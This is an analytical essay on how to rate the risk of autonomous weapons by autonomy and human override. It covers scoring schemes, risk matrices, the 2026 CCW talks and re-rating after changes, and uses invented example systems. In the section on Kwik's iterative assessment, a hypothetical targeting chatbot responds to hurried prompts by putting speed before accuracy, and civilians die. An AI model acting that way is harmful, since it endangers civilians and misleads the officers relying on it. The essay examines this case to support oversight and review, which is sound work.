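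Existing schemes allow the same fact to be counted twice. Nayak and colleagues explain that their override and time dimensions both represent the window in which a person can intervene, so 40% of their total score depends on that window. In the framework of Blanchard and colleagues, human supervision affects the hazard from autonomy, and a way to halt an attack counts separately as a response, so one supervisor with a stop button could lower the risk under both headings. The easiest way to avoid this is to record each fact once, next to the one score it may change.

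Careful bookkeeping won't prevent double counting if a rating is meant to predict harm. For that purpose, autonomy matters mainly because it affects how often a system errs and how often people can stop the errors. Once a rater has measured both, a separate term for autonomy penalises C a second time for being fast.

One reason to still include autonomy in the rating is that override probabilities come from tests whose results may not hold in war, and the autonomy score is a rough guide to what will happen if they don't. Some people also object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however rarely it chooses wrongly. But weighting autonomy is a poor way to account for that objection, because a good enough override score can always offset a high degree of autonomy. A ban on certain uses or a requirement for human approval would address the objection better.

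### Can autonomy and control both be high?

The ten-level scale of automation implies that more automation always means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off and puts the two on separate axes. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but previews the picture and lets the user tap a different point to focus on. A later paper in the same tradition, *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), also holds that greater autonomy does not necessarily mean less human control.

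The improved version of A from the discussion of hierarchies, with a two-minute veto and a better link, still has an autonomy score of 0.8, but its override probability is about 0.81, and only 0.9 wrong strikes per 100 get through. At any *w* above 0.43, the weighted score still rates it as riskier than B, even though B lets through 6.4.

Those figures are invented and do not show that anyone can build such a munition. A camera can show the user its mistake before it matters, and at worst the user loses a photograph. Shneiderman doesn't claim that every system can combine a high degree of autonomy with strong human control. He groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and he wants careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use to compensate for the lack of human control. Yet he also lists the Patriot shootdowns among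 the disasters of excessive autonomy. Patriot is a defensive weapon, and the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A rater should therefore measure the time available before concluding that a defensive system leaves too little for a human decision.

His axes also differ from the two criteria used here. His "human control" is much broader than override, since it includes telling a machine what to do and seeing what it is doing. He puts land mines low on both axes, apparently because they are simple devices, but a mine finds and attacks its victim with no human input, so its autonomy score here would be about 0.9, the same as C's. A rater can borrow the idea of two axes but not where he places particular systems. He leaves objective measures of control and autonomy for future research.

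People can also have too much control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, lists over-control as a risk alongside over-automation. The weighted score can't reflect over-control. If B's officer rejected all 100 recommendations, B's risk score would be lower than any other in the table at the same weight, even though the unit would have no targets left.

### A minimum that rejects the ship's gun

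Suppose a committee drops the weights and instead requires an override probability of at least 0.20. A and B pass, with 0.24 and 0.36. C fails with 0.06, although it produces the fewest wrong outputs. B also fails under heavy load, which seems right.

Few navies would accept a rule that removed the gun from a ship under missile attack, which helps explain why defensive systems often get exemptions. Nayak and colleagues face the same difficulty with autonomous cyber defences, which often have no real-time override by design because their value lies in reacting at machine speed. These systems therefore score badly on the most heavily weighted dimension. They see two ways to resolve this. One is to accept the low score as a fair warning that nobody can stop a misfire. The other is to set a separate threshold for defensive systems, with less weight on override and more on prediction and audit,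 but this would require choosing another set of weights.

A committee could instead let the minimum depend on the error rate. If it will tolerate at most T wrong outputs per 100 taking effect, and a system produces E wrong outputs per 100, the override probability has to be at least

1 − T/E

With T at 4, A needs 0.20 and just passes, while B needs 0.60 and fails. C, the gun, needs no override because it makes only one error per 100. The rule keeps it for that low error rate, which is a better reason than the label "defensive". A defensive gun that was wrong ten times in 100 would need 0.60, like B.

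An important advantage of the flat minimum is that it still protects people when the estimated error rate turns out to be wrong. Suppose an enemy learns to make friendly aircraft look like missiles, and C's error rate rises from 1% to 8%. The crew could stop very few of the wrong shots, so about 7.5 per 100 would take effect. A committee that waives the minimum for C is relying heavily on its test results holding up against a clever opponent.

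The committee should also state how to prove that a system meets any minimum. If A's operator caught 14 of 60 seeded errors, the 95% interval would run from roughly 14% to 35%, so A could be above or below 0.20. With an observed rate of 24%, the test would need around 300 seeded errors to give reasonable confidence that A is above 0.20. The committee should also specify whether the minimum applies with the radio working or under jamming.

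### The matrix and its critics

Blanchard and colleagues combine likelihood and severity in a grid, which they offer as a starting point.

| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
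| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The ratings of the three invented systems depend heavily on what the likelihood refers to. If it refers to a single output, the chance that a wrong output takes effect is about 1% for C, 4% for A, 6% for B and 9% for B under heavy load. All four figures fall in the left-hand column, so the risk is rated low if the harm is major and negligible if it is serious, though few people would call the risk negligible when a system passes a wrong target nine times in 100.

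The ratings change if the rater considers a whole operation. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike from ten munitions like A is about 32%, so the risk of a major harm is rated high. The chance that B passes at least one wrong target in an ordinary shift is over 99%, so the risk is rated extreme. Because the grid doesn't specify a period or number of uses, two honest raters could put B at opposite ends of the scale.

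Risk specialists have criticised such grids for years. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, as happened with the four cases in the left-hand column, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

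The grid above can also rate the larger of two risks lower. It rates a 19% chance of serious harm as negligible, but a 21% chance of moderate harm as low, which is one level higher. If serious harm meant ten deaths and moderate harm three, the expected deaths would be 1.9 for the negligible risk and about 0.6 for the low one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox in which an American military safety standard produces the same kind of reversal for two hazards to the environment.

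Matrices do worst when the rarest events cause the most harm. Cox found that in such cases they can lead to worse-than-random decisions. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that this pattern is common in assessments of terrorism. It may well be common with weapons too. C, for example, seldom errs but could bring down an airliner. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

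Blanchard and colleagues recognize these objections, mentioning continuous scales and uncertainty bands as possible improvements. They also worry that different authorities will choose different values for similar weapons, and they suggest adjusting the likelihood for the quality of the evidence. If a test puts the chance of a wrong strike in the lowest band but the evidence is weak, the rater might move the risk up one band. For a major harm, that would raise A from low to high. The adjustment rewards developers who test properly, which is a good reason to adopt it even with a different grid.

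The American standard MIL-STD-882E does not require software failure rates. According to LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, the standard is based on the assumption that engineers can't estimate these rates as they do for hardware. Its matrix combines severity with how much control the software has over the hardware, and the result determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. This is a reasonable way to allocate work before a system exists. But using control in place of likelihood would probably give B lighter checks than A, because B only influences a decision. B's many errors could then get less attention than they deserve.

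### Who should set the tolerance

No calculation can settle how many wrong strikes are acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues think a forum that includes armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations should decide. The forum would rate the use of a particular weapon in a particular context as broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions, or unacceptable. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the weapons cross borders. The people most likely to be hit by A may live in a country with little say in such a forum.

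To make the balancing explicit, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (interference with a principle × its abstract value) / (importance of the competing aim × its abstract value)

A result above 1 means the principle, such as protecting civilians, outweighs the military aim, and a result below 1 means the reverse. Suppose both have the same abstract value and the military aim has an importance of 2. If A's interference with civilian protection is 4 in a town and 1 in an empty desert, the results are 2 and 0.5, which support restraint in the town and use in the desert. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply numbers because states have no agreed basis for them. That seems wise, because an officer and an aid worker could enter different values and both get the answer they started with, though the formula would show where they disagree.

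Surveys are one source of evidence about what the public will tolerate. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The table gives the average ratings for the use closest to B and for the only use that combined lethal force with full autonomy.

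| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. An AI system that steered drones to jam enemy communications was much more popular, so autonomy seems to trouble people mainly when it is combined with lethal force. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one like A might well have scored lower.

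These gaps do not justify a value for *w*. The survey did not ask about vetoes or error rates, so it does not show how respondents would trade autonomy against override. Their answers also depend a lot on the wording. Taiwanese respondents rated the autonomous weapon 5.06 for appropriateness, yet their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 5.71 out of 7. Many people had no view. For each use, more than a quarter of respondents in France answered "cannot assess" or did not answer.

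The best predictor of support for military AI was how much good people expected AI to do for society. Chatbots could therefore change public tolerance of military AI even if no weapon changed. Jungherr and colleagues also left out Ukraine and other countries at war, where people have more reason than most to care about both incoming missiles and mistaken strikes. A forum could use the results to see which systems will need the most public justification, but public opinion can't be used to estimate how often B's officer fails to spot a bakery.

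Whoever sets the weights or the minimum should do so before seeing the scores. The improved version of A looks safer than B if *w* is below 0.43, and B looks safer if *w* is higher. The developer of either system could give respectable reasons for a weight that favors its own.

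## Minimum human control in international law talks

A committee that sets its own weights and minimums can relax them for the next weapon. A treaty could prevent this by banning some weapons regardless of their other merits, or by requiring that a person always be able to stop a weapon. States have discussed both options for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements call for human control, but the record of the talks suggests that override is one measure among several rather than a fixed minimum for every weapon.

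### Which weapons the elements cover

On the last day, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. System C, the ship's gun, is therefore covered even while its crew have set it to wait for approval, provided it could also fire by itself. A state could not take the gun outside the elements by promising to use only the manual mode.

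The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, picked by the people planning or carrying out an attack, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects. The definition covers only weapons that select within a class. It therefore covers System A, the loitering munition, when its operator enters "vehicles" and an area. The chair's example of a specific group is a particular formation, which is much like the Pentagon's example and leaves the same doubt about a formation that scatters.

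System B recommends targets but can't engage them, so it falls outside the definition. Most decision support is outside these talks for the same reason, including software that nominates targets faster than people can check them. If B were connected to armed drones and the combined system could strike without the officer's approval, the definition would probably cover it, even if the unit never switched off the approval step.

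### The wording on control

In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether complying with the law of war always requires human judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the alternative that people could sometimes exercise control less directly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Override would be a universal requirement only if human control were always required during selection and engagement.

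The July 2026 draft called for "human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, names four:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal and ethical questions
- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
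- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Only the last of these directly concerns override. Like the deactivation rule in the American directive, it need not include a way to cancel a single strike.

At the final session the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Delegations argued about the change at length, according to another transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel supported it because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might let a machine control itself. The chair also proposed text under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of an attack that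 it will comply with the law.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them were, although the details would vary by weapon. It pointed out that some, apparently including deactivation, already contained the word "can", so users would have to be able to take those steps but would not always have to take them. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but a weapons reviewer needs to know which they are.

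The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The following week, the chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the report contained a requirement of control and human judgement, a specification of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. Just before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record that, in its reading, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

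The late changes mostly weakened the text. A revision on 3 September removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, states were to refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair explained, in the United Nations transcript for 3 September, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought partly fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also calls the final report significantly watered down.

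Deactivation is unlikely to have become a universal duty in these talks. The measures were under negotiation until the end, so any rating that quotes them should use the text of the adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), not the July draft.

### What each side would refuse

The ICRC seeks two bans, one on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and one on those that target people. These bans depend on predictability and the type of target, not on the degree of autonomy or a human veto. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

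For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants targets restricted to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. These are less likely than other targets to be civilian by the time of the strike. The ICRC told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, relies more heavily on control. According to A News, it wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2025) also asked states to keep the definition broad and "reject the automation of killing". That last demand is an objection to autonomy itself, so a low error rate would not resolve it.

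Many states want a treaty, but they disagree about what it should contain. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans "must always remain in control" and that a protocol should separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 states, including France and Germany, had declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, and that Britain did not join them. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

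The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, including on how people exercise judgement. According to Pakistan, the United States proposed that people could act on their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. Like the Pentagon's directive, the proposal relies on judgement and planning, and override is only one way to apply that judgement.

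Russia calls human control an important element in complying with the law, but it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm in war, and it wants the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It relies on existing law as the standard and would have each state choose its own forms of control.

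China has made the most explicit use of both criteria. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes or controls them at any point in the task, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time. The paper seems to require all five characteristics for a weapon to be unacceptable. If so, hardly any real weapon qualifies, and a developer could avoid the category by adding an off switch. China's brief statement in September 2026 did not repeat the distinction. It supported further work on rules and a "mutually acceptable" mandate for that work.

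The table applies the main proposals to A and C. None of these rules is in force as a treaty, so the results are the most likely readings.

| Proposed rule | What it tests | A: loitering munition | C: ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Predictability | Depends on the area and its traffic | Probably passes |
| No weapons triggered by people | Type of target | Passes | Passes |
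| Only military objectives by nature | Type of target | Fails if its targets include ordinary vehicles | Passes against missiles |
| A person can deactivate the weapon | Override | Passes only while the link works | Passes |
| No weapons with all five of China's characteristics | Autonomy, override and others | Passes | Passes |

A's eight-second veto does not affect any of the first three results. If its operator limited the targets to tanks, A would pass the third rule even without the veto.

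### Missile defence

Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore argued against a universal override, saying that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

Norway answered that the wording doesn't require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a legal judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. Norway also wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians and a decision made before activation may not remain right.

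Singapore's objection is strong against a rule that a person must be able to prevent every wrong shot. C's crew stop only 6% of wrong shots in the invented figures, and the discussion of weights showed that the gun would fail even a modest minimum. But the objection doesn't work against Norway's version, or against a rule that the crew must be able to switch C off, since they can. If the crew learn that a friendly helicopter will pass in two minutes, they can easily pause the gun, even though they can't judge each incoming object in time.

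Such pauses could prevent more wrong shots than the emergency switch. Suppose half of C's wrong shots would be at friendly aircraft whose flights the ship knows about in advance. If the crew paused the gun for each of these flights, the error rate would fall from 1 to 0.5 per 100 outputs, and the wrong shots that take effect would fall from 0.94 to 0.47. The crew would also have to weigh the danger of being without the gun during each pause.

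A few observers want a stricter requirement than Norway does. In January 2026 they urged that human judgement and control always be retained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. If "always" means during each engagement, supporters have to accept either an exception for missile defence or ships that are more vulnerable to missiles.

### Whether existing law is enough

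Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. It wanted the text to describe the legal outcome and leave the decision-making process to states. This position has some merit, because a rule about process might reject C, which rarely errs, and accept B's approval step, which lets most errors through.

Outcomes become known only after the weapon has fired, so a reviewer who must approve A before anyone uses it needs something else to check. The rule against attacking civilians doesn't specify how many mistaken strikes in 100 make a weapon unlawful. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would give the reviewer a clearer test. It would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as sending A against army lorries in an empty desert, if the lorries counted as military only because of their use. The ICRC openly presents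 the restriction as an addition to existing law, and calling it a clarification would be misleading.

States also have different obligations under existing law. Türkiye pointed out that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, and accepted the word "must" in the elements only to the extent of its own obligations. Austria worries that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and Türkiye's reservation is a fair example of that concern. A treaty could narrow the differences, but only among the states that joined it.

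### Whether a nominal veto would pass

Nigeria asked for wording to rule out "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not become merely remote or procedural. Pakistan explained that the chair's proviso could allow this, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. For example, a diligent commander with no working radio exercises care but lacks the capacity to act.

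A requirement that a person be able to intervene would probably rule out A, because A strikes even when its link fails. If the designers made A hold its fire in that case, it would probably pass, although in the invented figures its operator would still miss half the errors. A system can therefore meet the requirement even if its operator often fails to intervene when it matters.

The July draft called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how weapons identify, select and engage targets, which are functions of the machine. To exclude nominal vetoes, a treaty would also have to require tests of the operator, for example with deliberately inserted errors, and states would have to agree on a pass mark. They are unlikely to agree soon, given how long they argued over the order of the words "judgement" and "control".

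Limiting the number of engagements is a more modest safeguard. The chair's revision dropped the explicit reference to it, on the view that "scale of operation" already covered it, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway suggested that a weapon could need some form of reauthorisation after a set number of engagements. Suppose a fault makes all of C's shots wrong and nobody notices for 40 engagements. A limit of five would stop the gun after the fifth until the crew reauthorised it. They might do so without checking, but unlike a veto, the limit protects people even when nobody has recognised an error.

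Britain warned instead that focusing on human responsibility at one point in a weapon's life could miss other controls. This is true of planning and maintenance, but counting such controls also makes the requirement easier to satisfy on paper, because a state could list a dozen of them for A and still have no way to save the minibus.

### The November decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on new rules. Before the meeting, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

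Early on Saturday 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under its new mandate for 2027 and 2028, the expert group will work on an instrument about applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

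Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Liu (2025) had warned a year earlier, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

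Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. According to A News, it reminded states that 163 of them had backed a call in a General Assembly committee the month before to negotiate an instrument.

This process will not produce a binding minimum for human override until at least 2028, so raters who apply one before then will have to take it from national policy or from the body that commissioned the rating. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another possible place to start negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so Russia and the United States could not block a treaty there on their own, but the treaty would not bind them unless they joined.

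## Repeating the rating after changes

A rater can say only that a system met a minimum in its last test. The software, the crew's workload, the enemy and the surroundings can change afterwards, and nearly every number in the earlier examples depends on at least one of them.

### What makes a rating out of date

Switching modes is the easiest change to make. Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. If the crew of System C, the ship's gun, stop approving each target and switch it to automatic, its autonomy score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A rater can prepare for this by rating every mode in advance.

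Retraining a model is harder to prepare for, because it can change which mistakes the system makes as well as how many. Suppose System B, which recommends targets, is retrained and its error rate falls from 10% to 8%. If the officer had learned to spot the old errors but notices only a tenth of the new ones, about 7.3 wrong targets per 100 go forward, up from 6.4, even though the model makes fewer errors. If the rating covers the whole chain from sensor to strike, which CSIS wants to treat as a weapon system, retraining a program that only labels buildings for B would also be a reason to repeat the rating.

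Giving operators more to supervise can weaken human override even when the software stays the same. With ten munitions like System A, a veto window overlaps another about 22% of the time, as calculated earlier, and with twenty it does so about 40% of the time. B's officer also missed far more errors under heavy load.

If jamming leaves A's link working 50% of the time instead of 80%, wrong strikes rise from 3.8 to 4.25 per 100. The indirect effect of jamming may be larger. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons may help make up for lost links and shortages of front-line personnel. A commander who is losing links and operators has good reasons to switch to a more automatic mode and give each remaining operator more munitions, so several of these changes may well happen in the same week.

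A new setting can matter more than any of this. In the earlier figures, moving A from an empty desert to an area with ordinary traffic raises wrong strikes from 0.76 to 3.8 per 100, with the same munition and operator.

The American directive covers some of these changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) quotes the directive's rule that an earlier approval does not cover a variant of a weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what officials approved. The number of weapons per operator is not on that list, so a unit could apparently double an operator's load without needing a new senior review. The annual review that the White House ordered in 2026 won't help, because it covers the directive's text rather than any particular weapon.

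### Kwik's Iterative Assessment

In a paper for the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, Jonathan Kwik adds that an assessment can become out of date even when only people's knowledge has changed. He calls this an "epistemic transformation" and illustrates it with two invented cases.

In the first case, drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern on the local clothing, seen from a particular angle. Testers had checked the region's usual clothing but not that angle. In the second, officers under pressure type hurried prompts into a chatbot that advises on targets, and it responds by putting speed before accuracy. The systems stay in use for a month while civilians die. Both faults were there from the start, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not apply.

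Under Kwik's remedy, Iterative Assessment, lawyers still examine a system before its adoption, but they treat their approval as provisional. The state then collects data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and the reviewers revise their conclusions as soon as the data requires it. For the drones, Kwik suggests that the reviewers might keep the approval but forbid use in regions where people wear such patterns. For the chatbot, he thinks withdrawing the approval would be reasonable.

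He expects that process to take longer than a month, so the units using a system have to reassess it too. After attacks, they use surveillance to check whether they harmed civilians, and report what they find to neighbouring units and their superiors. A platoon commander who sees one mistaken strike will probably blame bad luck, but reports from several platoons would show a pattern, and a superior officer could then restrict the drones across the region. The reports also go to the legal reviewers.

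Commanders must then act on what they know before the next attack. In the drone case, Kwik accepts a commander who stops using the drones, flies them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby, or uses them only for defence in places without civilians. He rejects continuing to fly them as long as nobody in sight is wearing distinctive clothing, because the commander knows only that the errors involve local civilians, and the explanation about clothing is still a guess. He would suspend the chatbot at once. Even if engineers then found the cause, he thinks it would be most prudent to retire the chatbot and test how other emotions in the prompts affect its answers, since a list of words to avoid would deal with only one emotion.

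The duty to review new weapons covers their study, development, acquisition and adoption, but he finds it difficult to derive a duty to keep reviewing them afterwards. He therefore recommends that the law be changed to require continuing review. For commanders, he argues that the existing duty to take precautions already requires a response once they have information that reasonably casts doubt on a system, and that carrying on regardless would be unreasonable.

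By Kwik's account, a commander's inaction is not unreasonable if the risk was not yet foreseeable, and a decision-maker who did not know of the risk lacks the intent needed for criminal liability. A unit that looks for its errors could therefore be more legally exposed than one that doesn't, which gives units a reason not to look. Kwik sets this problem aside by assuming good faith. A rater can remove part of the incentive by letting a rating lapse when the unit has kept no records.

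### Do commanders have the time and the data?

Kwik concedes that armed forces have valid reasons for rarely adopting measures such as tracking civilian harm after every attack. These measures take time, money and staff, and the tracking could divert surveillance from other work. He cites a 2024 study by Hathaway and Khan, which found that American assessments after attacks were often slow and based on incomplete data. In his chatbot case, the pressure that made the officers hurry probably also kept them from checking the results.

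He answers that forces should do as much as is feasible, and that manufacturers could build in the monitoring. Software could log every input and output automatically, as a flight recorder does. When data is limited, he wants commanders to assume the broadest plausible cause and take precautions against it.

Automatic logging deals well with the shortage of time but only partly with the shortage of data. A log can show that B labelled a building as a weapons store and that the officer approved it after four seconds, but somebody has to learn from another source that the building was a bakery. Broad precautions can also have serious drawbacks. Suspending a chatbot means going back to slower staff work, but a ship that switched off its gun after every unexplained error might not survive the next attack. Kwik allows for this in a footnote by leaving room for the commander to judge how critical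 the capability is.

### The records a rater needs

To update a rating from field use, a rater needs six kinds of record.

| Record | What the rater learns from it |
|---|---|
| Outputs, with the software version and mode | How many chances there were for an error, and which version produced them |
| Approvals | Which outputs went forward, and how many each person handled |
| Rejections, separate from non-responses | How often a person actually objected |
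| Decision times | Whether the person had time to look at the evidence |
| Link failures, with time and place | Whether override was possible, and whether jamming coincides with attacks |
| Later findings of error | Which outputs were wrong |

The last of these takes the most work to collect and is the easiest to leave out, but the others can't replace it. Suppose B makes 2,000 recommendations over 20 shifts and its officers reject 10. The usual officer in the earlier test example rejected about eight per shift, or 162 over 20 shifts, so 10 is suspiciously low. B may have improved so much that only 10 of its recommendations were wrong, in which case the officers could have caught every one, or the officers may have stopped checking.

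An audit can tell these apart. Say that auditors compare all 2,000 recommendations with later evidence and find that 200 were wrong. Even if all 10 rejections were of wrong recommendations, the officers caught

10 / 200 = 5%

The officers caught at most 10 of the 200 wrong targets, or 5%. If four of the recommendations they rejected were correct, they caught only 6, or 3%. At least 190 wrong targets went forward, compared with the 128 expected at the 36% catch rate assumed earlier. The old override probability no longer describes this unit, and the rater should withdraw it. The decision times may help show whether the officers were rushed or had come to trust the software.

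A commander with little time could reach the same decision by auditing a random tenth of the approvals. If auditors checked 200 of the 1,990 and found 19 wrong, the 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals would run from about 6% to 14%. That implies at least about 120 wrong approvals in total, so the officers would have caught no more than about 8% of the errors.

The sample has to be random, because looking only at attacks that led to complaints would miss those where nobody was left to complain. The auditors also need evidence that didn't come from B, or they will repeat its mistakes. They will still miss some errors, but counting those would only push the officers' catch rate further below 5%, because these are also wrong recommendations that went forward.

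C rarely fires, so its record grows slowly. Its crew should therefore also log near misses, such as a friendly aircraft that the gun tracked but did not fire at. Learning from near misses, as well as from incidents that harmed civilians, is already part of American army doctrine, which Kwik quotes.

### What other states can check

The rater needs access to the records to do any of this. Another state usually doesn't have that access, and it can't determine a weapon's autonomy from the outside either. Panwar concedes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that only the developer or user would know a system's actual risk level.

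Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons each gave off, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes. No comparable measurement exists for what an AI system will do. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armed forces would find this much too intrusive. Reading it would also prove little, because the owner could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors had left.

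Demonstrations have the same weakness. A state could invite observers to watch A wait for approval before each strike, but this would show only that A has such a mode, not that it lacks another one. If they watched a test with seeded errors, the result would apply only to the operators and software they saw that day. Observers have a better chance of noticing preparations for full autonomy. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials, which are difficult to hide.

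Altmann would check attacks after they happen. The treaty he and Gubrud propose would require a person to command each attack by an uncrewed weapon. The state would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given, and would itself keep the record. A sealed device with publicly known software would store the time and a hash of the record, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. A device on the weapon would log the moment of firing, which has to come after the command. Inspectors would collect the codes and, perhaps months later, ask for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. Suspicious signs would include reactions too fast for a human and a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

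This is a clever design, and Altmann expects it to add negligible cost because armed forces already record their remote attacks. A could not comply because it strikes when its operator does nothing, so there would be no command to record. C might be exempt as a defensive system under human supervision, although Gubrud and Altmann would require such a gun to wait for a human decision whenever time allowed.

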